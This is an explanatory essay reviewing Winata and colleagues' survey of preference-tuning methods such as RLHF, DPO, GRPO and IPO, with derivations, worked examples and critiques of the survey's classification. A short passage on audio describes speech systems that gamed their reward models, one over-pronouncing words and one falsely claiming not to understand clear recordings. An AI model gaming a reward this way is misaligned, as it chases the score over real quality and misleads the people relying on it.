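# Winata et al.'s Survey of Preference Tuning for Language, Speech and Vision Models

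## What the survey is and the ideas it assumes

Preference tuning trains generative models of text, speech or images so that their outputs match judgments of which of several outputs is better. It comes late in training. A language model first learns to predict the next word over a very large body of text, then to imitate example answers, and only after that learns from comparisons between answers. The most familiar version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with that release's success.

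Researchers have published dozens of preference-tuning methods, many with names that differ by a letter or two. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set out to sort and explain them in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*. The survey appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) in April 2025 (volume 82, pages 2595 to 2661), and about twenty of its pages are references. Four of its seven authors, Genta Indra Winata, Anirban Das, Shi-Xiong Zhang and Sambit Sahu, worked at AI Foundations, a group within the US bank Capital One. The other three, Hanyang Zhao, Wenpin Tang and David D. Yao, worked in Columbia University's department of industrial engineering and operations research. Winata, Zhao and Das contributed equally.

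The survey's stated aim is to review "all existing preference tuning methods" across text, speech and vision, classify them, describe how researchers evaluate the results, and list open problems. Some of the methods are its authors' own. Zhao, Yao and Tang helped develop Mallows-DPO, and Winata worked on MetaMetrics, which combines several reward models into one. The survey uses "alignment" as a synonym for preference tuning, though it notes that preference learning is only one approach to alignment.

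The survey's basic vocabulary is still current. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches RLHF through the same sequence of ideas and includes several of the same variants. But the training around preference tuning has changed. Lambert now describes preference tuning as one of three parts of a language model's later training, between the imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

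### One prompt, two answers

An example from Lambert helps explain all the basic terms. A user tells a chatbot that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One possible answer says bluntly that the user will be fine and should practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Another calls the panic a normal reaction and suggests one quick run-through, then rest. Both give sensible advice, but most people would probably prefer the second. Nobody could write a rule that picks the better answer to every such message, but it is much easier to ask people to compare two answers.

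The chatbot is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives a probability to each possible output for a prompt. A language model computes that probability one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When a person reads both answers and picks the warm one, the prompt and the two answers become a preference pair, with the warm answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The person does not have to say why they prefer it or how strongly.

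Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which scores answers. It is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones. It usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 in which a wider gap between two scores means a higher probability that people pick the higher-scoring answer. That probability depends only on the gap, so the scores have no natural zero.

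Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) normally comes before preference tuning. Somebody writes a good reply to the panicking user, and the model learns to reproduce it token by token. Lambert points out that this teaches the model one specific text, whereas a preference pair shows what makes a whole answer better and what to avoid. Comparisons are also often easier to collect than expert-written answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

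A policy trained only to maximize the reward model's score will go wrong. If the people who made the comparisons preferred sympathetic answers, the policy might offer sympathy to someone who asked about train times. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference policy, and add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the reference policy. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those in its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

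The same terms apply to pictures and sound. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. For these models, the two "answers" are two pictures made from the same description, and a person picks the better one.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Winata and colleagues take their outline of RLHF for language models from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application in which each comparison had four outputs to choose from. The classic large example is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The contractors then ranked competing outputs for 33,000 prompts,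 and the researchers trained the reward model on these rankings. Finally, they trained the policy on 31,000 further prompts without human labels, using the reward model in place of the contractors' judgments. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

The algorithm in that last step was proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each round, the policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and the program subtracts the KL penalty from the score. A second trained network, the value model, estimates how much reward to expect. PPO makes the answer's tokens more probable if it did better than expected and less probable if it did worse. PPO also limits the size of each update, so that one batch of scores that are high by chance cannot change the policy too much.

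This takes a lot of memory because the training loop uses the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value model. It also leaves many settings to choose. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes a typical set-up, in which the value model starts as a copy of the reward model and the KL penalty has a fixed weight of 0.05. For larger reward models, the researchers cut the weight to 0.0325 because they thought a better reward model would be harder to exploit and so would need a smaller penalty.

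Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes most of this machinery. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known mathematical result. For any way of scoring answers, the policy that best trades score against the KL penalty is the reference policy with high-scoring answers made more probable. Conversely, any policy implies a set of scores, in which an answer ranks high if the policy makes it more probable than the reference policy does. The policy can therefore serve as its own reward model, and developers can train it directly on preference pairs. Given the panicking user and the two replies, a DPO update makes the warm reply more probable and the blunt one less probable, relative to the reference policy. The model does not have to generate answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue. Their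 models had up to 6 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest InstructGPT.

PPO and DPO also differ in where their training outputs come from, which the survey describes using two distinctions that are easy to confuse. Online methods collect new outputs during training, while offline methods use a dataset fixed beforehand. On-policy training uses outputs from the model being updated, while off-policy training uses outputs from another model. PPO is online and on-policy. DPO is offline and off-policy when it uses a published dataset of answers written by other chatbots. Training can also be both online and off-policy, for example if a developer keeps collecting new answers from a rival's chatbot during training.

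Methods that mix online and offline training are common. In iterative DPO, which the survey calls a hybrid, the current model writes a batch of answers, a labeler marks the better ones, DPO trains on that batch as if it were a fixed dataset, and the cycle repeats. The labeler in online training can be a person, a reward model, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that decides which output is better.

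### The layout of the paper and its two versions

The survey has nine chapters. After the introduction, chapter 2 defines the terms and the classification scheme. Chapter 3 describes the phases of training and lists the reward models, datasets and pre-trained models used in it. The pre-trained models are grouped by how openly their makers release them.

Chapter 4 covers online methods. These include PPO, related methods that drop the value model, online forms of DPO, and methods that train a model to imitate the best of its own answers. The chapter also covers reinforcement learning for diffusion models and Nash learning, which aims to find a policy whose answers do at least as well as any other policy's in direct comparison. Chapter 5 covers offline methods, mainly DPO, and includes a table comparing its objective with those of ten variants. Chapter 6 is short and covers methods that combine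 approaches or fit neither category. One of them, RTO, uses a DPO-trained policy to compute a reward for each token, then runs PPO on those rewards. Another is called P3O, a name also used for a different algorithm in chapter 4. The descriptions of the two are so similar that the survey probably contains a mix-up.

Chapter 7 covers methods that don't change how the model is trained, and chapter 8 covers evaluation. Chapter 9 discusses weaknesses in the evidence and proposes seven research directions, including multilingual tuning, speech, a common benchmark, and an explanation of what preference tuning changes inside a model.

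The authors posted a preprint in September 2024. They submitted the survey to JAIR that November, so the differences between the November 2024 text and the published one probably arose during review. The biggest is chapter 7, which is entirely new; the preprint goes straight from combined methods to evaluation. Chapter 9 gained a section on the unreliability of LLM judges and a one-paragraph section on privacy and safety, which mentions RLHF with privacy-preserving training, RLHF under an explicit safety constraint, and work arguing that current safety training is "shallow". The chapter on offline methods gained newer work on images, including a method by several of the survey's authors. In this method, a vision-language model criticises a generated image, and an edited version of the image is then used as the preferred one in a preference pair.

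The published version also discusses DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released after the preprint. The survey cites R1 as proof that group relative policy optimization (GRPO) improves reasoning. GRPO is an algorithm that generates several answers to one question and scores each against the group's average, so it needs no value model. The survey also mentions a follow-up, Dr. GRPO, whose developers argue that two of GRPO's normalising steps bias training and can be removed. The discussion is brief and omits the difference between learning from human preferences and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the training signal comes from checking answers. This difference matters in a survey of human feedback because Lambert puts R1 in the second category, so R1's success is good evidence that GRPO works but doesn't show much about learning from human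 judgments.

### Alignment without training

The new chapter 7 covers five families of methods that steer a model while it is in use, without changing its original training.

In-context alignment works through the prompt. One method uses only a carefully written system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message) and as few as three examples of the desired style. Another rewrites the user's prompt so that the model handles it better. For the panicking user, a system prompt specifying a calm and encouraging tone might be enough.

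Reward-model-based alignment generates several answers and uses a reward model to select among them. The simplest form, best-of-N sampling, generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Test-Time Preference Optimization takes the best and worst answers, has a language model explain why one is better than the other, uses the explanation to write improved answers, and repeats the process.

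Vector-based alignment treats a preference as a direction in the space of a model's weights. Subtracting a base model's weights from those of an aligned version gives an "alignment vector", which developers can scale and add to another copy of the base model. One group used the idea in reverse by training a deliberately biased model, extracting the direction of the bias, and using it to remove bias from other models.

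Decoding-time alignment methods intervene as the model generates each token. Some use a reward model to adjust next-token probabilities, and others blend an aligned model's predictions with an unaligned model's. In this category, the survey also includes a method that finds attention heads (small components inside the network) associated with truthful answers and shifts their activity as the model generates text.

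Model merging, the fifth family, combines the weights of whole models. A developer can train one policy for each preference, such as brevity or warmth, and average their weights to suit each user. The number of training runs then grows linearly with the number of preferences, whereas training a separate model for every combination would make it grow exponentially.

Many of these "training-free" methods still depend on trained models. Best-of-N needs a trained reward model, an alignment vector needs an already aligned model, and merging needs several trained policies. Winata and colleagues acknowledge this for some of the methods. The methods do avoid retraining the main model each time preferences change.

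The chapter's comparison is mostly about who has to supply the extra computation, and when. RLHF or DPO can take days and needs a large collection of preference data, but afterwards each answer takes no more computation than before. Methods that work at the time of use can adapt at once and with far less data, but they often call the model several times for a single reply, which makes replies slower. Generating sixteen candidate answers for every question is a small expense for a service with a hundred users but a serious one for a service with a hundred million.

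The survey finds "no conclusive evidence" that either approach consistently does better on quality, and it advises readers to choose by resources and purpose. That conclusion is fair given how little evidence the chapter contains. The closest it comes to a direct comparison is a remark that Test-Time Preference Optimization improved on DPO baselines, for which the survey gives no figures. The conclusion therefore reflects a lack of good comparisons in early 2025, not evidence that the two approaches perform equally well.

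## How the survey classifies methods, what it covers and how it was received

Winata and colleagues built the survey's main classification for methods that change a model by training it, and most of the training-free methods in chapter 7 fall outside it. They use the classification in a large table that has a row for each method and ticks in the columns that apply. They say there are five categories but describe four: sampling, modality, language and reward granularity. There would be five if they counted the on-policy/off-policy and online/offline distinctions separately, since the sampling category covers both.

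Modality is the kind of data a method handles, which can be text, speech, vision, "kinesthetic" (presumably movement, such as a robot's) or other. The language category separates English, non-English and multilingual work. Reward granularity is the size of the unit that receives a score, either a whole output or a single token (in an image, a patch).

The ticks show which kinds of data each method's developers worked on, though according to the caption a method may extend to others. This probably explains why identity preference optimization (IPO), a well-known variant of DPO, is listed under "other" and has no tick for text. Its developers demonstrated it on a synthetic bandit problem, a toy task of choosing among a few options.

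### The families of methods

Of the 54 methods in the table, 30 are online. Six of these belong to the PPO family. Three more follow REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm. These three don't use PPO's value model but still need to estimate the expected reward. ReMax uses the score of the answer the model would give if it always chose the most probable next token. GRPO uses the average score of its group of answers, and RLOO uses the average score of every answer in the group except the one being judged.

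Four methods are online forms of DPO and differ mainly in what labels the pairs and how often the model generates new ones. OAIF uses an LLM judge at every step, while Self-Rewarding has the model judge its own answers. OPTune saves computation by regenerating only the answers with the lowest scores.

Four more methods are "SFT-like". RAFT, for example, repeatedly fine-tunes the model on its own answers that a reward model scores highly. The two Nash learning methods, NLHF and SPPO, don't assume that a single score can represent people's preferences. Both train the model to beat an opponent, which is a blend of the current model and the reference policy in NLHF and the current model itself in SPPO. The other eleven online methods are "multi-modal", with six under diffusion models and five under vision-language models, which take both images and text.

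The offline group has 21 methods, and 17 of them are DPO and its relatives. Among the rest are SLiC-HF, which pushes the probability of a chosen answer above that of a rejected one by a set margin, and Diffusion-DPO, which adapts DPO to image generators. POVID trains vision-language models to avoid false descriptions. Its rejected answers contain errors that GPT-4V inserted. The last three methods in the table are RTO, the second P3O and ExPO. ExPO moves a model's weights further in the direction that preference tuning moved them, without more training.

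The survey's online and offline labels do not always match its definitions. The table lists RRHF, one of the SFT-like methods, as online, but the method sounds offline as the survey describes it, because RRHF collects its answers before training, from the model itself, other models and human writers.

### What the table counts

A count of the ticks shows how unevenly the survey covers the subjects in its title. A method can have ticks in several rows.

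| | Online | Offline | Combined or either | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All methods | 30 | 21 | 3 | 54 |
| Text | 30 | 19 | 2 | 51 |
| Vision | 11 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| Speech | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kinesthetic | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Multilingual | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Token-level reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The survey's table has a column for speech, but nothing in it is ticked. The survey acknowledges in its introduction that speech applications have "not been much explored", and its lists of resources support this. They include three speech models (BAT, SpeechGPT and Reka), of which only the last two had preference tuning. They also include three preference datasets for images, the largest with more than 500,000 examples, but none for speech.

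The two automatic measures of speech quality are SpeechLMScore, which converts a recording into tokens and calculates how predictable they are to a speech model, and SpeechBERTScore, which compares generated speech with a reference recording. These don't measure preference either, so listeners could dislike a voice that scores well on both.

The table is also an incomplete index to the survey. It omits two DPO variants, f-DPO and RSO, that have their own sections in chapter 5. It lists BPPO, the only kinesthetic method, but the text doesn't describe it. The table credits CPO to Guo and colleagues, while the text credits it to Xu and colleagues, so it is safer to check the original paper before citing a method.

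### Three methods in the wrong place

The count of zero for speech is partly due to a classification error. DLPO is ticked for text and vision and listed among the vision-language models, although the survey's text correctly describes it as a way of tuning text-to-speech models. Chen, Byun and colleagues (2024) worked with WaveGrad 2, a diffusion model that generates the sound wave directly. Many other speech systems first produce a spectrogram, a picture of sound frequencies over time, which makes the task more like image generation. Chen's group deliberately avoided that step. If DLPO were classified correctly, speech would have one method and vision would have thirteen.

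The error matters because the paper's main finding is a difference between speech and images. Chen and colleagues tried five reinforcement learning methods on the same speech model. Two of them, reward-weighted regression and DDPO, had worked for image generators but did not improve the speech. They could not stop the model from drifting too far from its starting point. The three methods that penalised drift did improve the speech, and DLPO, which uses the diffusion model's original training loss as the penalty, did best. A reader who finds DLPO among the vision methods could easily and wrongly assume that image techniques carry over to speech.

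The survey misclassifies RLHF-V. Its text introduces the method as a variant of PPO, and its table lists it as online. But in *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) describe their algorithm as a new variant of DPO, and they trained on a fixed set of about 1,400 examples. People corrected the false parts of a vision-language model's answers to questions about images. Each corrected answer was then paired with the original, with the correction as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. By the survey's definitions, this is an offline method and belongs beside POVID.

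The table's granularity tick for RLHF-V is also doubtful. It classifies the method as scoring whole outputs, but RLHF-V is designed to give more weight to the segments people corrected than to the words they left unchanged. A segment is longer than a token and shorter than an answer, so it fits neither of the survey's two levels.

The third error is that the survey confuses two algorithms called P3O. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced one of them in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*. Fakoor, Chaudhari and Smola (2019) had already used the name in *P3O*, for "policy-on policy-off policy optimization". The survey describes Wu's method as interleaving off-policy with on-policy updates and using the "effective sample size" to control how far apart two policies can be. This description matches the abstract of the 2019 paper almost word for word, so the mix-up is certain, and the survey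 never explains Wu's method.

That is a loss, because Wu's method addresses a problem specific to preference tuning. A reward model's scores have no natural zero, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. But Wu and colleagues point out that it can change what PPO learns. Their algorithm generates two answers to each prompt and uses only the difference between their scores, so the ten points cancel out. The algorithm also needs no value model.

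Fakoor and colleagues designed their algorithm to reuse old data safely. They tested it on Atari games and simulated robots, where the reward comes from the environment rather than from human preferences. The effective sample size is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how useful old data still is for updating the current policy. When it is high, the algorithm gives old data more weight and relaxes the penalty for moving away from the older policy. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) adapts this idea to the later training of large language models, where it replaces PPO's fixed limit on updates, which developers otherwise have to tune for each task and model size.

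### Preference tuning for sound and images

The best available count of the speech research that the survey could have missed comes from Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025), whose *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* systematically reviews work on speech, music and other sound. In March 2025 they searched for papers from 2020 onwards that contained one of three audio words ("audio", "music" or "acoustic") and one of four preference-learning terms, such as "RLHF" or "DPO". They covered six leading machine learning and audio venues and the most-cited fifth of the matching arXiv preprints, and followed up 60 works that these papers cited. Of the 521 papers they screened, 30 (about 6%) applied preference learning to audio.

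The 6% is a share of search results, which included 92 surveys and 182 papers that were about neither audio nor preference learning. A looser search would have produced a lower figure without any change in the field, so the 6% doesn't measure what share of audio research uses preferences or what share of preference research concerns audio.

The count of 30 is more informative, but it is probably too low. The citation threshold makes recent papers less likely to qualify, and a single reviewer decided what to include. DLPO is missing, although it meets the review's criteria. The count is also broad, since half of the 30 papers analyse emotion, mostly by recognising it in speech, and don't generate anything. Eleven papers appear in the review's table of modern training methods, and four of those used preferences or ratings from people. The others used automatic scores or pairs built so that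 one recording was better.

Broukhim and colleagues also write that existing surveys of preference learning "strictly remain in the text modality". They cite two surveys in support, but not Winata and colleagues' survey, whose journal version had appeared seven months earlier. Taken literally, the claim is wrong because the Winata survey covers images at length, though the claim is nearly right for sound.

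Recent speech work has had to replace large collections of human judgments with other signals. SpeechAlign, one of the systems in the survey, ranks speech made from real recordings above speech made from synthetic tokens. Emo-DPO ranks a sentence spoken with the intended emotion above the same sentence spoken with a different one. The follow-up to DLPO, *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), takes its reward from a program that predicts how listeners would rate a recording, rather than directly from listeners.

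Such rewards can fail in ways specific to sound. The review describes a text-to-speech system, Seed-TTS, that learned to speak slowly and over-pronounce its words, which made them easier to transcribe but less natural. Another system, Step-Audio, learned to claim that it had not understood clear recordings. Its developers added those responses to the reward model's training data as rejected examples. Human judgments are also less consistent for music than for text. In one music project, two annotators agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 75% for text summaries.

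Work on images is further along, but the survey's vision column combines two problems. The first is generating images that people like. Researchers have large sets of human comparisons for this, and they have adapted several language methods to diffusion models. DPO became Diffusion-DPO, and KTO, which learns from examples individually labeled good or bad, became Diffusion-KTO. The second problem is getting a model to describe images accurately. Here the output is text, and the preference is mostly for descriptions without invented details.

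In RLHF-V, a small amount of careful feedback greatly reduced the second problem but did not solve it. On a test of detailed image descriptions, 12.2% of RLHF-V's answers mentioned an object that was not there, compared with 38.1% for LLaVA-RLHF, a rival trained on about seven times as many examples. But when Yu and colleagues had people check for a wider range of mistakes, including wrong positions and numbers, they found at least one in 55.5% of RLHF-V's answers and 72.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's.

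### A rival classification

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) criticize the survey's classification most directly. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, they call it a "simplified taxonomy" that overlooks technical distinctions within its broad categories, and they say the same of a survey by Gao and colleagues. They wrote this in March 2025, a month before the journal version of Winata et al.'s survey came out, so they were criticizing the preprint.

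This is a fair criticism of the table. Of its 54 rows, 32 have the same ticks (text, English, whole output), and another 13 differ only by a tick for vision. Among the 21 offline methods, 14 are indistinguishable. KTO and SimPO are the same on the survey's axes, although KTO can learn from unpaired answers and SimPO needs no reference policy.

The criticism is less convincing when applied to the whole survey. The preprint already had separate sections on the main DPO variants, and the journal version presents eleven loss functions side by side. The survey covers the technical distinctions, but its classification does not organise them.

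Liu and colleagues base their own four axes on the parts of the DPO loss. The first is data strategy, which covers the quality, form and granularity of the feedback. The second is the learning framework, including whether training is online or offline. The third is the constraint that keeps the policy near the reference policy, and the fourth is model properties, such as a bias towards long answers. These axes separate methods that the other table groups together. Mallows-DPO goes under data because it accounts for people disagreeing more about some prompts than others, while a variant that penalises length goes under model properties.

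Liu's scheme is narrower in scope. Its axes are built from the DPO loss, so they have no natural place for Nash learning or for image methods that adjust a generator by backpropagating the reward through its denoising steps. None of its four main axes covers modality or language. Winata and colleagues wanted categories that would fit chatbots and image generators equally well, and such general categories inevitably capture little of how two chatbot methods differ. Liu's scheme is clearly better for choosing among DPO variants, but Winata's older scheme is more useful for finding gaps in the research, provided the reader corrects the speech column.

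Other surveys divide the field differently. According to Liu and colleagues, a survey by Wang and colleagues uses the headings reinforcement learning, reward modelling, feedback and optimization, which overlap because reinforcement learning is a kind of optimization. Xiao and colleagues group DPO papers by research question, which Liu and colleagues argue hides the connections between methods.

Liu's group also cites the survey for a much larger claim, that DPO variants have achieved "unprecedented success across diverse domains". The survey's table supports this only weakly. None of its 17 rows for DPO and its direct relatives has a tick for vision or speech, and the only work on images is Diffusion-DPO, POVID and the misfiled RLHF-V.

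## How the survey derives the methods from one objective

KTO and SimPO have the same ticks in the survey's table, but a model learns different things from their formulas. Winata and colleagues explain most such formulas by starting from one objective, which combines a model of how people choose between two answers with a trade-off between reward and distance from the reference policy.

### The objective

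The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into a probability. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. To train a reward model, developers minimise $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over their preference pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.

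The policy $\pi$ should then maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The KL penalty is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x))$ over those answers, and $\beta$ sets its weight. With $\beta=0.1$, an answer that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference policy loses 0.23 points.

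### Reinforcement learning with and without a value model

Text consists of discrete tokens, so developers cannot backpropagate the reward's gradient through a sampled answer to the model's weights. They use reinforcement learning instead. REINFORCE moves the weights along $(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)$, where $R$ is the answer's score after the KL penalty and $b$ is a baseline, an estimate of the expected score. Subtracting the baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction, as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled answer. The difference $R-b$ estimates the answer's advantage.

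PPO estimates an advantage $\hat A_t$ for every token $t$ with the help of its value model, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big).$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated the batch. If $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a token has a positive advantage, raising its probability by more than 20% does not increase the formula's value any further for that batch. The survey describes PPO only in words and first prints this expression under GRPO.

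Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that language models do not need most of PPO's machinery. Its safeguards suit policies whose updates are large and noisy. After pre-training and SFT, a language model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its updates are much steadier. In their runs, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it made no meaningful difference to learning. They also question whether token-by-token estimates are useful, because the reward model scores only the finished answer.

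Their alternative is RLOO, whose baseline for each answer is the average reward of the others. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this gives an unbiased estimate of the advantage. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, subtracts the average of the whole group and also divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

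In GRPO, every token in an answer receives the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, which keeps the advantage simple to compute. Doing without a value model saves a lot, because that model is typically as big as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). However, GRPO requires more sampling. Lambert notes that developers often run it with far more answers per prompt than PPO, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

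Suppose a model answers one prompt four times and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO's advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other three answers from each answer's reward. That mean is 1/3 for an answer with reward 1, so its advantage is 2/3, and 2/3 for an answer with reward 0, so its advantage is −2/3. On this prompt, the two algorithms' advantages differ only by a constant factor. If all four answers earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that GRPO then learns from the prompt only through the KL term, so its training program collects samples with nonzero advantages before each update.

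The factor by which GRPO scales advantages varies across prompts. This is one of two objections to GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO. If half of 64 answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing by it doubles the advantages. If only one is right, the standard deviation is about 0.12, and dividing by it multiplies the advantages by about eight. Very hard and very easy questions therefore get extra weight.

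The other objection is that GRPO favours long wrong answers and short right ones, because it averages over the tokens in each answer. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 receives −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the same bias.

Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, leaving the reward minus the group average, which is ±0.5 in the example. Multiplying by 4/3 gives RLOO's ±2/3, and the appendix of the Dr. GRPO paper proves the equivalent result for groups of any size. Dr. GRPO is therefore essentially RLOO with PPO's clipping, though the survey does not make this connection.

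The length problem comes partly from how the algorithms are implemented. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divided by answer length, although PPO's formula does not. The DeepSeek-V3 report leaves that division out of its formula for GRPO. Comparing the algorithms therefore requires looking at the code as well as the name.

Dr. GRPO's tests used mathematics problems with a program checking the answers, and they dropped the KL penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero. A checking program stays accurate however far the policy drifts, but a reward model trained on human comparisons does not. The argument for dropping the penalty therefore does not apply to preference tuning, though the argument against the two divisions does.

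### From the same objective to DPO

DPO's derivation begins by solving the objective on paper. For a given reward, define

$$\pi_r(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a little algebra, the objective for one prompt becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_r)$. The policy has no effect on the first term, and the second is at its best, zero, only when $\pi=\pi_r$. So $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy. If the reference policy gives two replies equal probability and one scores a point higher, the optimal policy makes the better reply 2.7 times as probable when $\beta=1$, and about 22,000 times as probable when $\beta=0.1$.

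Nobody can use this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues instead take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. Putting the policy under training in place of the optimal one then gives the DPO loss:

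$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta h),\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}.$$

This is the reward model's loss with the policy's own log-ratios in place of the scores. The quantity $\beta h$ is the margin.

The derivation assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the reference policy gives some probability to every answer that matters, and that the network can represent the optimal policy. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the last of these a standard assumption that the derivation needs. The pairs must also be numerous and varied enough to determine the rewards. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, rewriting the reward in terms of the policy still allows every pattern of preferences that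 the Bradley-Terry model allows.

Ideally, the reference policy wrote both answers in each pair. If developers use a public dataset and do not have the model that wrote its answers, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the reference policy to imitate the chosen answers.

### One pair under several losses

A single preference pair shows how the variants differ. Suppose the chosen answer has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −40 under the policy being trained and −42 under the reference policy. The rejected answer has 30 tokens and log-probabilities of −45 and −44, respectively. Let $\beta=0.1$.

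The chosen answer has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 1, so $h=3$ and the DPO margin is 0.3. The loss is $-\log\sigma(0.3)$, or about 0.554, down from 0.693 at the start of training. DPO weights each update by $\sigma(-\beta h)$, which is 0.43 here. The weight shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so training can keep widening the margin indefinitely.

IPO replaces the logarithm with a square, $(\beta h-\tfrac12)^2$, which gives 0.04. The update is zero at a margin of 0.5 and reverses beyond it. The formula comes from a different reward, the probability that an answer beats one from a fixed comparison policy. That probability cannot exceed 1, whereas under Bradley-Terry an answer that always wins needs an infinitely higher score. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) adds that a separately trained reward model restrains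 the policy. DPO has no such model, so its policy may end up always giving the same answer.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that IPO's solution depends on how developers sampled the answers as well as on the reference policy. IPO's target is also relative to the reference policy, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out. In the example, the target is $h=5$. If the reference policy had favoured the rejected answer by 8, a model that met the target would still favour that answer by 3.

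The survey's main formula sets this target at 1/2, but a later table of loss functions has $(x-1)^2$, which would double the margin at which training stops. The original form, $(h-1/(2\beta))^2$, gives a loss of 4 instead of 0.04 for this pair but is minimized at the same margin as the main formula, so 1/2 is the value to use.

SimPO drops the reference policy and divides each log-probability by the answer's length. The chosen answer's log-probability averages −2 per token and the rejected one's averages −1.5, so SimPO ranks the rejected answer higher, although DPO already ranks this pair correctly. With SimPO's own $\beta$ at 2 and a target margin of 0.5, the input to the logistic function is $-4+3-0.5=-1.5$, and the loss is about 1.70.

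According to *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), SimPO's ranking matches the likelihoods that the model uses when generating text, while DPO's ranking often does not. In this example, SimPO's match holds only for the average likelihood per token. The chosen answer as a whole is about 148 times as probable as the rejected one. Dropping the reference policy also saves memory, though *SimPO* (2024) acknowledges that DPO could save as much if developers ran the reference policy separately from the training step.

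The other main variants make smaller changes:

- KTO scores each answer separately against a moving reference point, so it needs no pairs.
- ODPO requires a wider margin when the chosen answer is much better than the rejected one.
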